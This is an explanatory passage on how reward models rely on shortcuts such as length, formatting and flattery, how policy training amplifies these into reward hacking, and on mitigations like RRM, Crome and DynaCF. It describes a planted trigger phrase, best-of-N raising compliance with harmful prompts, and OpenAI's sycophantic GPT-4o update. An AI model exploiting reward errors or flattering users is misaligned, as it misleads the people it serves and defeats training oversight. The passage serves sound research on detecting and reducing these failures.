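These averages do not show how well the models do on hard pairs, since a model with an average of 83.9% could rank as few as 52% of them correctly if it made no mistakes on the others. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a more recent study of reward models that write out their evaluations, also averages over the three levels. The Qwen3 8B baseline in *DynaCF*, which used ordinary Bradley-Terry training on a newer base model, still scored only 49.8% on hard pairs, compared with 90.3% on easy ones. The second Skywork series has probably also improved on hard pairs, since *Patterning in Practice* found a large gain between the two generations on similar pairs.

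Reasoning before judging helps most clearly with missing competence. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long answers, most models that output only a score reached about 70% on mathematical reasoning, while models that generate text before judging exceeded 90%. A model that works through a proof can find an error it would otherwise miss. Catching such errors could raise accuracy on hard pairs without reducing the weight the model gives to style, as in the last row of the worked example.

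### Changing the surface and keeping the meaning

RM-Bench compares styles that its designers chose in advance. Another approach is to alter the text in ways that should not matter and check whether the reward model still prefers the same answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to pairs from RewardBench and tested ten reward models that were among the leaders on that benchmark in December 2024. The main test is whether the ranking stays the same. Ideally the scores would too, but a change that keeps the meaning, such as putting an answer in ten quotation marks, may also make the answer less pleasant to read.

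The table gives accuracy before and after seven of the changes. The first two models output a score for each answer. The third is a generative model, which reads both answers and names the better one.

| Change | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Gemma 27B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Swap neighbouring letters in half of the words | 91% → 84% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 88% |
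| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Exchange the formats of the final maths answers | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Add "bad" comments to correct code and "good" to incorrect code | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |
| Add "bad" comments to both | 93% → 93% | 80% → 60% | 99% → 99% |
| Append each program to the other, where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 80% → 49% | 99% → 49% |

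RewardBench's maths pairs let a model use formatting as a shortcut, because every correct answer puts the result in a box and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. Part of its original score therefore came from the formatting, though the model also uses the mathematics, or its accuracy would have fallen much further.

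The code comments also mislead the models, since accuracy falls well below 50%. Adding the same comment to both programs has no effect on the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, so their errors come from the difference between the comments. With lookalike letters, accuracy falls towards 50% but stays above it, as would be expected if the models could no longer read much of the text. That is closer to a lack of competence than to a shortcut.

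The results for paraphrases are harder to interpret because a paraphrase may remove a stylistic feature that the model relied on, or it may slightly change the meaning. Wu and colleagues used a language model to write the paraphrases and checked only a small number by hand. Even so, the overall ranking of scoring models is unreliable. The model with the highest accuracy on the unaltered pairs was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes.

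Accuracy also misses changes in score that leave the ranking intact. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore measure the probability P that the reward model gives to the better answer. If a change lowers P from 95% to 55%, the ranking is still correct, but the model is now almost guessing. They apply ten kinds of change, including typing errors and different answer styles, and compute an effect size for each:

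effect size = average fall in P / standard deviation of the falls.

They then test whether the average fall could be due to chance, correcting for testing ten changes at once. A reward model fails if the fall is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a limit that the user sets. This test comes closer than accuracy does to measuring shortcut reliance, but P changes little when margins are large. Reducing the margin from 4 to 2 lowers P from 98% to 88%, while reducing it from 6 to 4 lowers P only from 99.8% to 98%.

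More recent work extends these tests to other preferences and other kinds of input. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences, using 1,097 cases, each with four answers in controlled styles and paraphrased versions of the prompts. The best of the 24 models tested ranked 70% of pairs correctly. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) paraphrases the instructions for a robot's task and checks whether models that evaluate the robot's movements change their evaluations. Some models were accurate on average but gave different evaluations for equivalent instructions, while others were consistent but wrong.

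### What "out-of-distribution" means in practice

A test may contain the same shortcut as the training comparisons even if its pairs come from a different dataset. Researchers often call such a test out-of-distribution. If the longer answer is better in 80% of its pairs, the length-only model will score 80% there too and appear to have generalised. RewardBench has this weakness, since a reward model can do better on many of its pairs by recognising the style of a strong language model or, in maths, a boxed answer.

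A lower score on a new dataset is also ambiguous, because the new prompts may cover subjects the reward model handles less well. But researchers can easily measure the shift in a suspected shortcut without running a reward model. They can count how often the chosen answer is longer in the training data and in the test set, and do the same for lists, apologies or any other feature they can detect. A fall from 80% to 30% would be a large shift. If the two figures were similar, the test set would be little use for measuring reliance on length. RM-Bench and the exchange of maths formats avoid the problem by building the shift into the test.

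Large training sets also make it harder to tell which prompts are unfamiliar. Liu, Zeng and colleagues drew their comparisons from more than 40 public sources, so a benchmark may well contain the same kinds of prompt. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. Good results from many of those models are therefore weak evidence that different approaches generalise.

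### What scale and more varied data have changed

Size alone has not removed shortcuts. In the first RM-Bench results, NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model averaged 69.5%, slightly less than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, although it did better on hard pairs, at 56.1%. Wu and colleagues found similar drops in accuracy in small and large models, and the largest drops were sometimes in large ones. When a prompt told the model to play an amoral character, one 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety questions fell from 91% to 8%, while a 3-billion-parameter reward model stayed at about 90%.

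Model size does help when the training data are better. In the second Skywork series, the average RM-Bench score rises from 74.4% with 0.6 billion parameters to 78.7% with 1.7 billion, 81.6% with 4 billion and 82.6% with 8 billion. Each increase in size adds less than the one before. The change in data matters more, since even the smallest of these models scores higher than the first-series model with 27 billion parameters.

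Liu, Zeng and colleagues began with about 80,000 comparisons and ended with 26 million. In the early rounds, they looked for comparisons similar to those that the current reward model got wrong, retrieving up to eight for each error and fewer for pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. This method should supply more pairs in which a shortcut and quality disagree, although the larger amount of data may also have helped. The newer base models cannot explain the whole gain, because a second-series model built on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 81.1%, while the first-series model built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 64.7%.

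Adding paraphrases to the training data has a smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model on open-ended conversations and another on the same data plus paraphrased answers that kept the original scores. Adding the paraphrases reduced the average accuracy drop on altered pairs from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points for chat and from 20.7 to 18.2 for reasoning. A penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently reduced the drops further, to 7.9 and 15.8 points, but accuracy on unaltered chat pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The benefit extended to changes not seen in training, such as typing errors.

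Researchers disagree about whether generative reward models handle new tasks better than models that only output a score. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends generative models that judge each step of a solution, arguing that they transfer across domains and score-only models do not. But in *RMGAP*, score-only models had the best balance between accuracy and consistency, and generative ones did much worse on writing. Both could be right if written reasoning mainly makes a model more competent, which helps more with checking a calculation than with judging an essay.

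Reward models in the second Skywork series, which were trained on broader data, also still use other shortcuts, such as preferring answers that agree with a user's wrong suggestion or that contain invented details. RM-Bench doesn't test for either preference, so a reward model's score on it can keep improving while both preferences remain.

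## How policy training amplifies a shortcut

Policy training can turn a reward model's slight preference for length, flattery or formatting into a strong tendency in the policy. On a fixed set of test pairs, a reward model that relies on length misjudges only the pairs in which the longer answer is worse. During policy training, however, the policy writes the answers itself, so it can keep adding any of these features for as long as the score rises, well beyond anything in the reward model's training comparisons.

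### The optimised policy

At the policy that best balances the score against the KL penalty, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires the quantity

r(x, y) − β × ln [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)]

to be the same for every answer to a prompt. Otherwise the policy could improve by moving probability towards the answers where it is higher. Rearranging gives

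policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". For two answers A and B with a margin of m = r(x, A) − r(x, B), this becomes

policy(A) / policy(B) = [reference(A) / reference(B)] × e^(m / β).

A margin has the same effect in the formula whatever its source, so the policy moves towards a shortcut as readily as towards quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of m means odds of e^m that an annotator prefers A. Policy training multiplies the relative probability of A by those odds raised to the power 1/β. For example, triple spaces raised one Skywork model's score on political questions by 0.41, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 60% for the triple-spaced version. With β at 0.1, the probability of that version relative to the normal one is 60 times higher under the best policy than it was before training.

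Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank all pairs identically can therefore produce different policies if their scores differ in scale.

### An example with quality and length

Suppose that each answer has a quality q and a length l, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Under the reference policy, the two are independent and normally distributed. The reward model gives them equal weight, but the true value of an answer falls when it is much longer or shorter than average:

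score = 0.5q + 0.5l
true value = q − 0.25l²

Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential shifts its mean and leaves its spread unchanged. Here the means of q and l both shift by 0.5/β. The KL divergence is half the sum of the two squared shifts.

| β | Mean quality and mean length | KL (nats) | Average score | Average true value | Correlation of score and true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
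| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 16 | 4 | −0.25 | −0.31 |

The average score keeps rising, but true value peaks at 4 nats and returns to its starting point by 16. This over-optimisation happens because the loss in value from length grows with the square of the length and eventually cancels the continuing improvement in quality.

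The last column shows the correlation between score and true value among each policy's answers. As 1/β increases, true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value among the policy's current answers, so it stops rising when that covariance reaches zero. The reward model is the same in every row and looks fairly good on the reference policy's answers. Testing it only on those answers would not show that it becomes useless at 4 nats and misleading after that.

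If the weight on length were zero, training with β at 0.125 would move mean quality to 4 and leave length unchanged. True value would be 3.75, at a KL of 8 nats. This is the best case for removing a shortcut, because quality and length are independent, the score measures quality equally well everywhere, and there is no other shortcut.

A shortcut does not have to make true value decline. If extra length neither helped nor harmed, true value would equal quality and keep rising. Half of the policy's KL would still go toward length, so the policy would need twice the KL to reach the same quality.

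### How far best-of-N can move

Best-of-N applies pressure by selecting among samples. If a fraction F of the reference policy's answers score below a given answer, choosing the best of N makes that answer N × F^(N−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers gives the KL formula introduced earlier, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.2 nats for 8 samples and 3.2 nats for 64. The formula is an upper bound because the KL is lower when answers tie or repeat.

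In the quality-and-length example, the best of 8 samples has an average true value of 0.58, and the best of 64 has 0.82. True value starts to fall only after a few hundred samples, and reaching a KL of 16 nats would take about 24 million. Best-of-N is not always this safe, since a hundred samples were enough to do harm in the earlier example with three possible answers.

### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

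In the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, the "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The reward models trained on these labels had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the team optimised against them with best-of-N or PPO. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

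best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)
PPO: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a sets how steeply the curve rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. The quality-and-length example follows the first formula exactly, with a = 1 and b = 0.25. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one, whereas a single pass through four times as many comparisons gave a large improvement. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold score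 peaked at almost the same KL.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward cannot explain the decline, because with such noise the gold score would rise more slowly than the reward model's score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. They give the example of a reward model that still favours longer answers after extra length has stopped helping. They had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments, but they did not measure how much length contributed to these curves.

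The experiment cannot detect a shortcut that the gold model shares with the smaller models, because the gold score rewards that shortcut too. The experiment also leaves out mistakes that human annotators make.

Developers can delay the decline by collecting new comparisons of the policy's answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a PPO run into k such rounds adds b × d × ln k to the final gain. They assume, without testing it, that a and b stay the same in every round.

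Later work confirms the general pattern and finds that the amount of preference data limits how far optimization can raise the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The team drew up to 8,192 answers on new prompts and found the number of answers at which the gold score peaked. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

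Growth this slow has practical consequences. If the gain followed the curve exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The paper derives the curve from an upper bound,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain K, only more comparisons can raise the bound. With 300,000 comparisons, that point is 13.3 nats if p is 1 and 6.4 nats if p is 0.001. Developers cannot read a safe KL from the formula, because p is a theoretical quantity that they do not measure.

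The derivation assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so it does not include shortcuts. It explains why gains run out but not why they reverse. The experiments used only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they do not show whether the law holds for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, over-optimisation in DPO and related methods can appear before training has completed one pass through the preference data.

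### What PPO learned from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced a single shortcut from the preference data to the policy. They trained reward models and PPO policies from 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, with human preference labels. Stack contains technical answers from StackExchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both a better and a worse answer.

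One study separated length from other improvements by sorting answers into groups spanning 20 tokens of length and comparing scores before and after PPO within each group. Any gain in reward not explained by these within-group differences came from the shift to longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
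| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the preference for length grew from the annotators to the reward model to the policy. Annotators chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The policy then more than doubled the length of its answers. The reward model had learned little else that was useful, since it ranked only 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly. It scored both answers almost equally in most of its training pairs, and its few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly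 favoured the longer answer.

The comparison within length groups probably understates the improvement in quality. If an answer grows from 100 to 230 tokens because it covers more of the question, the method attributes the whole gain to length.

For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. PPO did about as well with this formula as with the learned reward. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may be biased towards long answers, but such a bias could not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the length-only policy, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy's answers became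 more descriptive as they grew longer. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's answers averaged 167 tokens and won 53% of comparisons.

These reward models were small and inaccurate by current standards, so the exact shares may not apply to newer ones. Fein and colleagues found newer reward models that sometimes favour short answers instead of long ones, and the same mechanism would push a policy trained on them towards brevity.

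### Why a KL penalty only partly protects

In the quality-and-length example, β determines where on the curve training ends. The best β gives a true value of 0.75, while removing the shortcut makes 3.75 possible. The KL divergence is the same for a change in length as for an equal change in quality.

Experiments with PPO are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made training settle at a lower KL but did not improve the gold score at any given KL, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

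Singhal and colleagues tripled the usual penalty. On WebGPT, the average answer fell from 230 tokens to 120, but the total gain in reward also fell, from 0.82 to 0.20. Length still accounted for 85% of the smaller gain, and the simulated judges preferred answers from the policy trained with the usual penalty. On RLCD, the stronger penalty did not shorten the answers.

Policies with similar KL divergence from the reference policy can be over-optimised to different degrees. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* studied training that rewards varied output instead of closeness to the reference policy. KL grew to similar levels in models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but only the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at those levels. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable, so the penalty is useful, but a KL limit chosen for one model may not suit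 another.

Training can also amplify rare errors that a test set might miss. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a feature that raises its score by 5 without improving it. These answers add only 0.005 to the reward model's average error. But with β at 0.5, training multiplies their relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000, and the best policy writes them 96% of the time. With β at 2, it writes them about 1% of the time.

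Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure regret, which is how far the trained policy's true value falls below the best policy's. A sufficiently small test error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret. They show that similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

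A KL penalty fails more completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach any average score while its KL stays close to zero and its true value is no better than the reference policy's. Suppose one answer in a million scores 1,000 points too high. A policy that writes this answer 1% of the time raises its average score by 10 with a KL of only 0.08 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL could raise the average by at most 0.4.

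Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one was very improbable under the original model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from that model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases.

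Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. Since Gao and colleagues saw a decline, they suggest that the errors there depended on true value, so that answers with inflated scores also tended to be worse. The same is true of the quality-and-length example, where scores are normally distributed and true value falls only because the answers with the most extra length are bad.

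### Why ensembles share the problem

Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose five models each score a response as 0.5q + 0.5l plus independent noise, where q is quality and l is length. The average has a fifth of the noise variance but the same weight of 0.5 on length. Taking the lowest of the five scores also leaves that weight unchanged, because all five contain the same length term.

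Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share shortcuts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that optimising against one reward model might not raise the score under another trained on the same data, so the models did not share all their errors. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and they generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Policies could still exploit reward errors with either kind of ensemble, because some errors were similar in every member.

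Later designs mostly try to reduce the computation ensembles need or make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some designs whose members share most of a network and others that average the parameters of several reward models. In one comparison it cites, ensembles whose members each had their own small set of adapter weights resisted exploitation better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final scoring layer. More variety helps with a shortcut only if it changes how much the members rely on that shortcut. Different starting points cannot guarantee this when every member is trained on data with the same preference for long answers.

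### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, describes this kind of failure in a deployed system. The company reported that it released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

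The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A modest change in the weights of two rewards can have this effect. In an invented example, the main reward subtracts 1 point from a flattering answer and user ratings add 1. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, the flattering answer loses 0.6 points. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it gains 0.2. At a β of 0.1, the best policy goes from making the flattering answer about 400 times less likely, relative to a plain one, to making it about 7 times more likely.

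OpenAI's usual evaluations did not catch the problem. Offline tests looked good, and the users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's account of the cause is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but it is an early assessment of several changes made at once, and the company did not publish the reward measurements that would show how much each change contributed.

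### When the policy does not pick up a shortcut

A reward model's reliance on a feature affects the policy only if the feature varies among the answers that the policy samples. In the quality-and-length example, mean length moves by

weight on length × variance of length / β.

With β at 0.125, the shift is 4 when the standard deviation of length is 1. If nearly all answers have the same length and the standard deviation is 0.1, the shift is only 0.04, although the reward model is just as biased. This may explain part of the result for Stack in the study by Singhal and colleagues. Answers there were already close to the length limit before PPO, so writing more could add little reward, and over half of the reward gain came from changes other than length. They add that technical questions may also depend more on features other than length.

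GRPO can weaken this protection because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. Suppose eight answers are equally good and differ slightly in length, so that their scores run from 1.00 to 1.02. They then receive the same rewards as if their scores had run from 1 to 3. A small bias can therefore guide training on prompts where the policy's answers hardly differ in quality.

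Some features are too rare for training to find. If the reference policy writes triple spaces in one answer in a million, then at that rate a run that samples 300,000 answers has about a 26% chance of producing even one. The formula for the optimised policy assumes that training can reach every possible answer, so it overstates the risk from such features. Training can still reach a rare feature gradually if more common variants of it also raise the score.

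Low optimization pressure also limits how much the policy exploits the shortcut. In the worked example with β at 2, mean length changes by only 0.25, and true value is higher than before training.

A bias in the reward model may also have no visible effect for reasons that are harder to identify. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps of GRPO with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models that favoured answers without a hedge in Fein and colleagues' tests. The policy's expressed confidence and accuracy changed only in runs where the researchers added a length penalty. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.02), so it is unlikely to explain why the preference for confident answers had no effect in the original run.

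## Changing the training examples and their weights

Developers can reduce a reward model's reliance on a shortcut by adding comparisons or by changing how much existing ones count in the loss. In the earlier example, the longer answer won 80 of every 100 pairs, which gave the length-only model a weight of ln(80/20), or 1.39. If developers add 60 pairs in which the shorter answer is better, the longer and shorter answers each win 80 pairs, and the best weight is zero. They can get the same result without new data by counting each of the 80 pairs won by the longer answer as a quarter of a pair.

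Pairs labeled as ties have a weaker effect. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer, so 100 ties between a long and a short answer bring the longer answer's share to 65% and the weight to 0.62. More ties shrink the weight further but never to zero.

Reweighting works only if the data already contain pairs in which the shortcut and quality disagree. Otherwise, developers need new pairs.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

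Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, build new pairs from answers already in the dataset. They shuffle the dataset twice, so each prompt has its own two answers and four answers to other prompts. This gives 14 new pairs per prompt. In eight, one of the prompt's own answers is paired with a borrowed one and is labeled the winner. The other six pair two borrowed answers and are labeled ties.

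Each answer now wins under its own prompt and loses under other prompts, whatever its length or formatting. In the 80% example, adding all 14 pairs would reduce the longer answer's share of wins to 52% and the length-only model's weight to 0.08. The new pairs also balance bold text, emojis and stock opening phrases, so nobody has to identify length as a shortcut beforehand.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model much. The team therefore trained a first reward model on 700,000 ordinary comparisons, ran it on half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. They then trained a second model on these and the original pairs, 2.4 million in total. Both reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google language model, and compared two answers instead of scoring each one separately.

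Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that maths and code depend less on features unrelated to the prompt, which could explain a lack of improvement but not a four-point drop. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) retested the method on a single dataset in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* and found an overall gain of only 1.3 points. Reasoning improved and safety got worse in their test, the reverse of the original result, so the effect on each category seems to depend on the data.

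The original team also used both reward models for best-of-N and DPO. For DPO, they sampled five answers per prompt from Gemma and trained the policy on the two the reward model ranked best and worst. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, first with the ordinary reward model and then with the new one. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for differences in length between the compared answers.

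| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9% → 47.7% | 50.1% → 53.2% | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 40.5% → 62.8% | 57.6% → 63.0% | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5% → 52.5% | 41.1% → 43.3% | 2,416 → 1,723 |

The unadjusted win rates rise by only 2 to 5 points, so most of the improvement comes from answers that are much shorter and still win about as often. The benefit grows with optimisation pressure. Going from 8 to 64 samples adds about 4 points to the length-controlled win rate with the ordinary reward model and 15 with the new one.

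In another experiment, the team planted a shortcut by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the chosen answers before training. They later added the phrase to a random share of the best-of-N candidates. If 5% of candidates have the phrase, a reward model whose scores don't depend on it selects such an answer 5% of the time. A reward model that always scores answers with the phrase above those without it selects one 34% of the time with 8 samples and 96% with 64. The new reward model selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did.

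None of the added pairs contains two answers relevant to the prompt. A flexible model could therefore fit all of them by ignoring length in irrelevant answers while still relying on it to choose between relevant ones. The team's proof that the method removes shortcuts assumes this can't happen, because it treats a feature's influence on the label as the same for every prompt. The best-of-N results are better evidence, because the new reward model chose shorter answers from samples all written for the prompt.

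### Rewriting an answer to change its quality

Borrowed answers teach a reward model to value relevance, but not to distinguish a correct answer from a subtly wrong one. Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, generates pairs to teach this distinction. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, changing as little else as possible. Crome ranks an improved version above the original, and the original above a worsened version.

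Such a rewrite can change surface features too, since an answer usually grows when it gains missing facts. Crome therefore also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither version answers that question, so the extra length should earn nothing. For ties, the loss is

−½ log P − ½ log(1 − P),

which is lowest when P is 0.5 and the margin is zero. The team does the same with pairs from the original dataset, and keeps mainly the generated pairs that an ordinary reward model finds uncertain or gets wrong.

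The table compares three reward models built on Gemma-2-9b-it that compare two answers directly.

| Reward model | Held-out pairs from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

We would expect a reward model that relies less on shortcuts to show a small loss on the original source and a large gain elsewhere. But some of the gain may come from Gemini's judgement of quality, which enters the training data through the rewrites. When the team used a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, to write the pairs, accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. Adding any of the kinds of tie that the team tried gave better results than training with only the improved and worsened versions.

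The evidence on how Crome affects the policy comes from best-of-N selection with a Gemma policy. With 4 samples, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's selection in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%, with ties in the rest. With 32 samples, the figures were 45% and 22%. More samples produced fewer ties, but Crome's selection still won about twice as often as the ordinary model's.

On a safety test, selecting among more answers with best-of-N made the policy comply with harmful prompts more often under both reward models, but the increase was smaller under Crome. Going from 2 samples to 32 raised the rate from 32.8% to 42.1% under the ordinary model and from 32.2% to 39.4% under Crome.

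### Rewriting an answer to change its length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses rewritten answers to address only length bias. The team sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant. Length-divergent variants keep the original answer's meaning but match the length of the other answer in the pair, while content-divergent variants keep the original length but change the content, for example by removing details.

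A reference model then scores each original pair and its length-divergent variants. A pair counts as length-biased if the model's preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons, and 47% of the pairs met this criterion. For example, if the model favours a long answer A over a short answer B, but favours B once A is cut to B's length, the team trains the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer A to an equally long version of A with worse content. This gave about 412,000 training pairs.

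The reversal is weak evidence for the new label for B, because it shows that length decided the reference model's choice, not that B is better. The annotator may have chosen A for its content, and the procedure discards that choice. The reference model is also called OpenLLaMA-3B, the same name as the untuned language model used elsewhere in the study. If the reference model was not trained on preferences, many of the reversals could be noise.

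The reward model's results fit this concern. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 49% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, and from 48.6% to 50.6% on RewardBench. The model no longer favours length, but its accuracy on both tests is close to chance. Updating only a small set of adapter weights left accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs at 25%, so the method needed full retraining to work.

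Even so, PPO with the retrained reward model produced a better policy. Its length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for PPO with the original reward model. The unadjusted rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and the answers became 45% shorter. Shorter answers alone cannot explain the improvement, because a policy trained with ODIN, a method that scores length separately, wrote answers of similar length and won only 11% of comparisons. The retrained reward model may be more accurate on answers from the policy it was used to train than on the benchmark pairs.

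### Weights that change during training

*DynaCF* uses edited answers to measure shortcut reliance, but trains only on the original pairs. Before training, a set of rules produces a few edited versions of each chosen answer. The rules remove headings and bullet points, shorten redundant text, tone down confident or flattering phrases and delete repetition. They keep every number and equation in maths answers and preserve the program's logic in code.

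During training, the current reward model scores the chosen answer and its edited versions against the same rejected answer. With m as the original margin and m′ as the margin after an edit, the pair's weight is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of edits that make m′ negative
weight = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where μ sets an extra penalty for edits that reverse the preference. Suppose the original margin is 2 and two edited versions have margins of 1.7 and 1.5. Then s is 0.4, and the pair counts as 0.6 of a pair. If removing the formatting lowers the margin from 2 to 0.5, the pair counts as only 0.1. The weight multiplies the pair's usual Bradley-Terry loss. The first 5% of training uses full weights, and the extra scoring adds 12–13% to the cost.

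The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, where the incorrect answer in a hard pair has the more attractive style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, *DynaCF* | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
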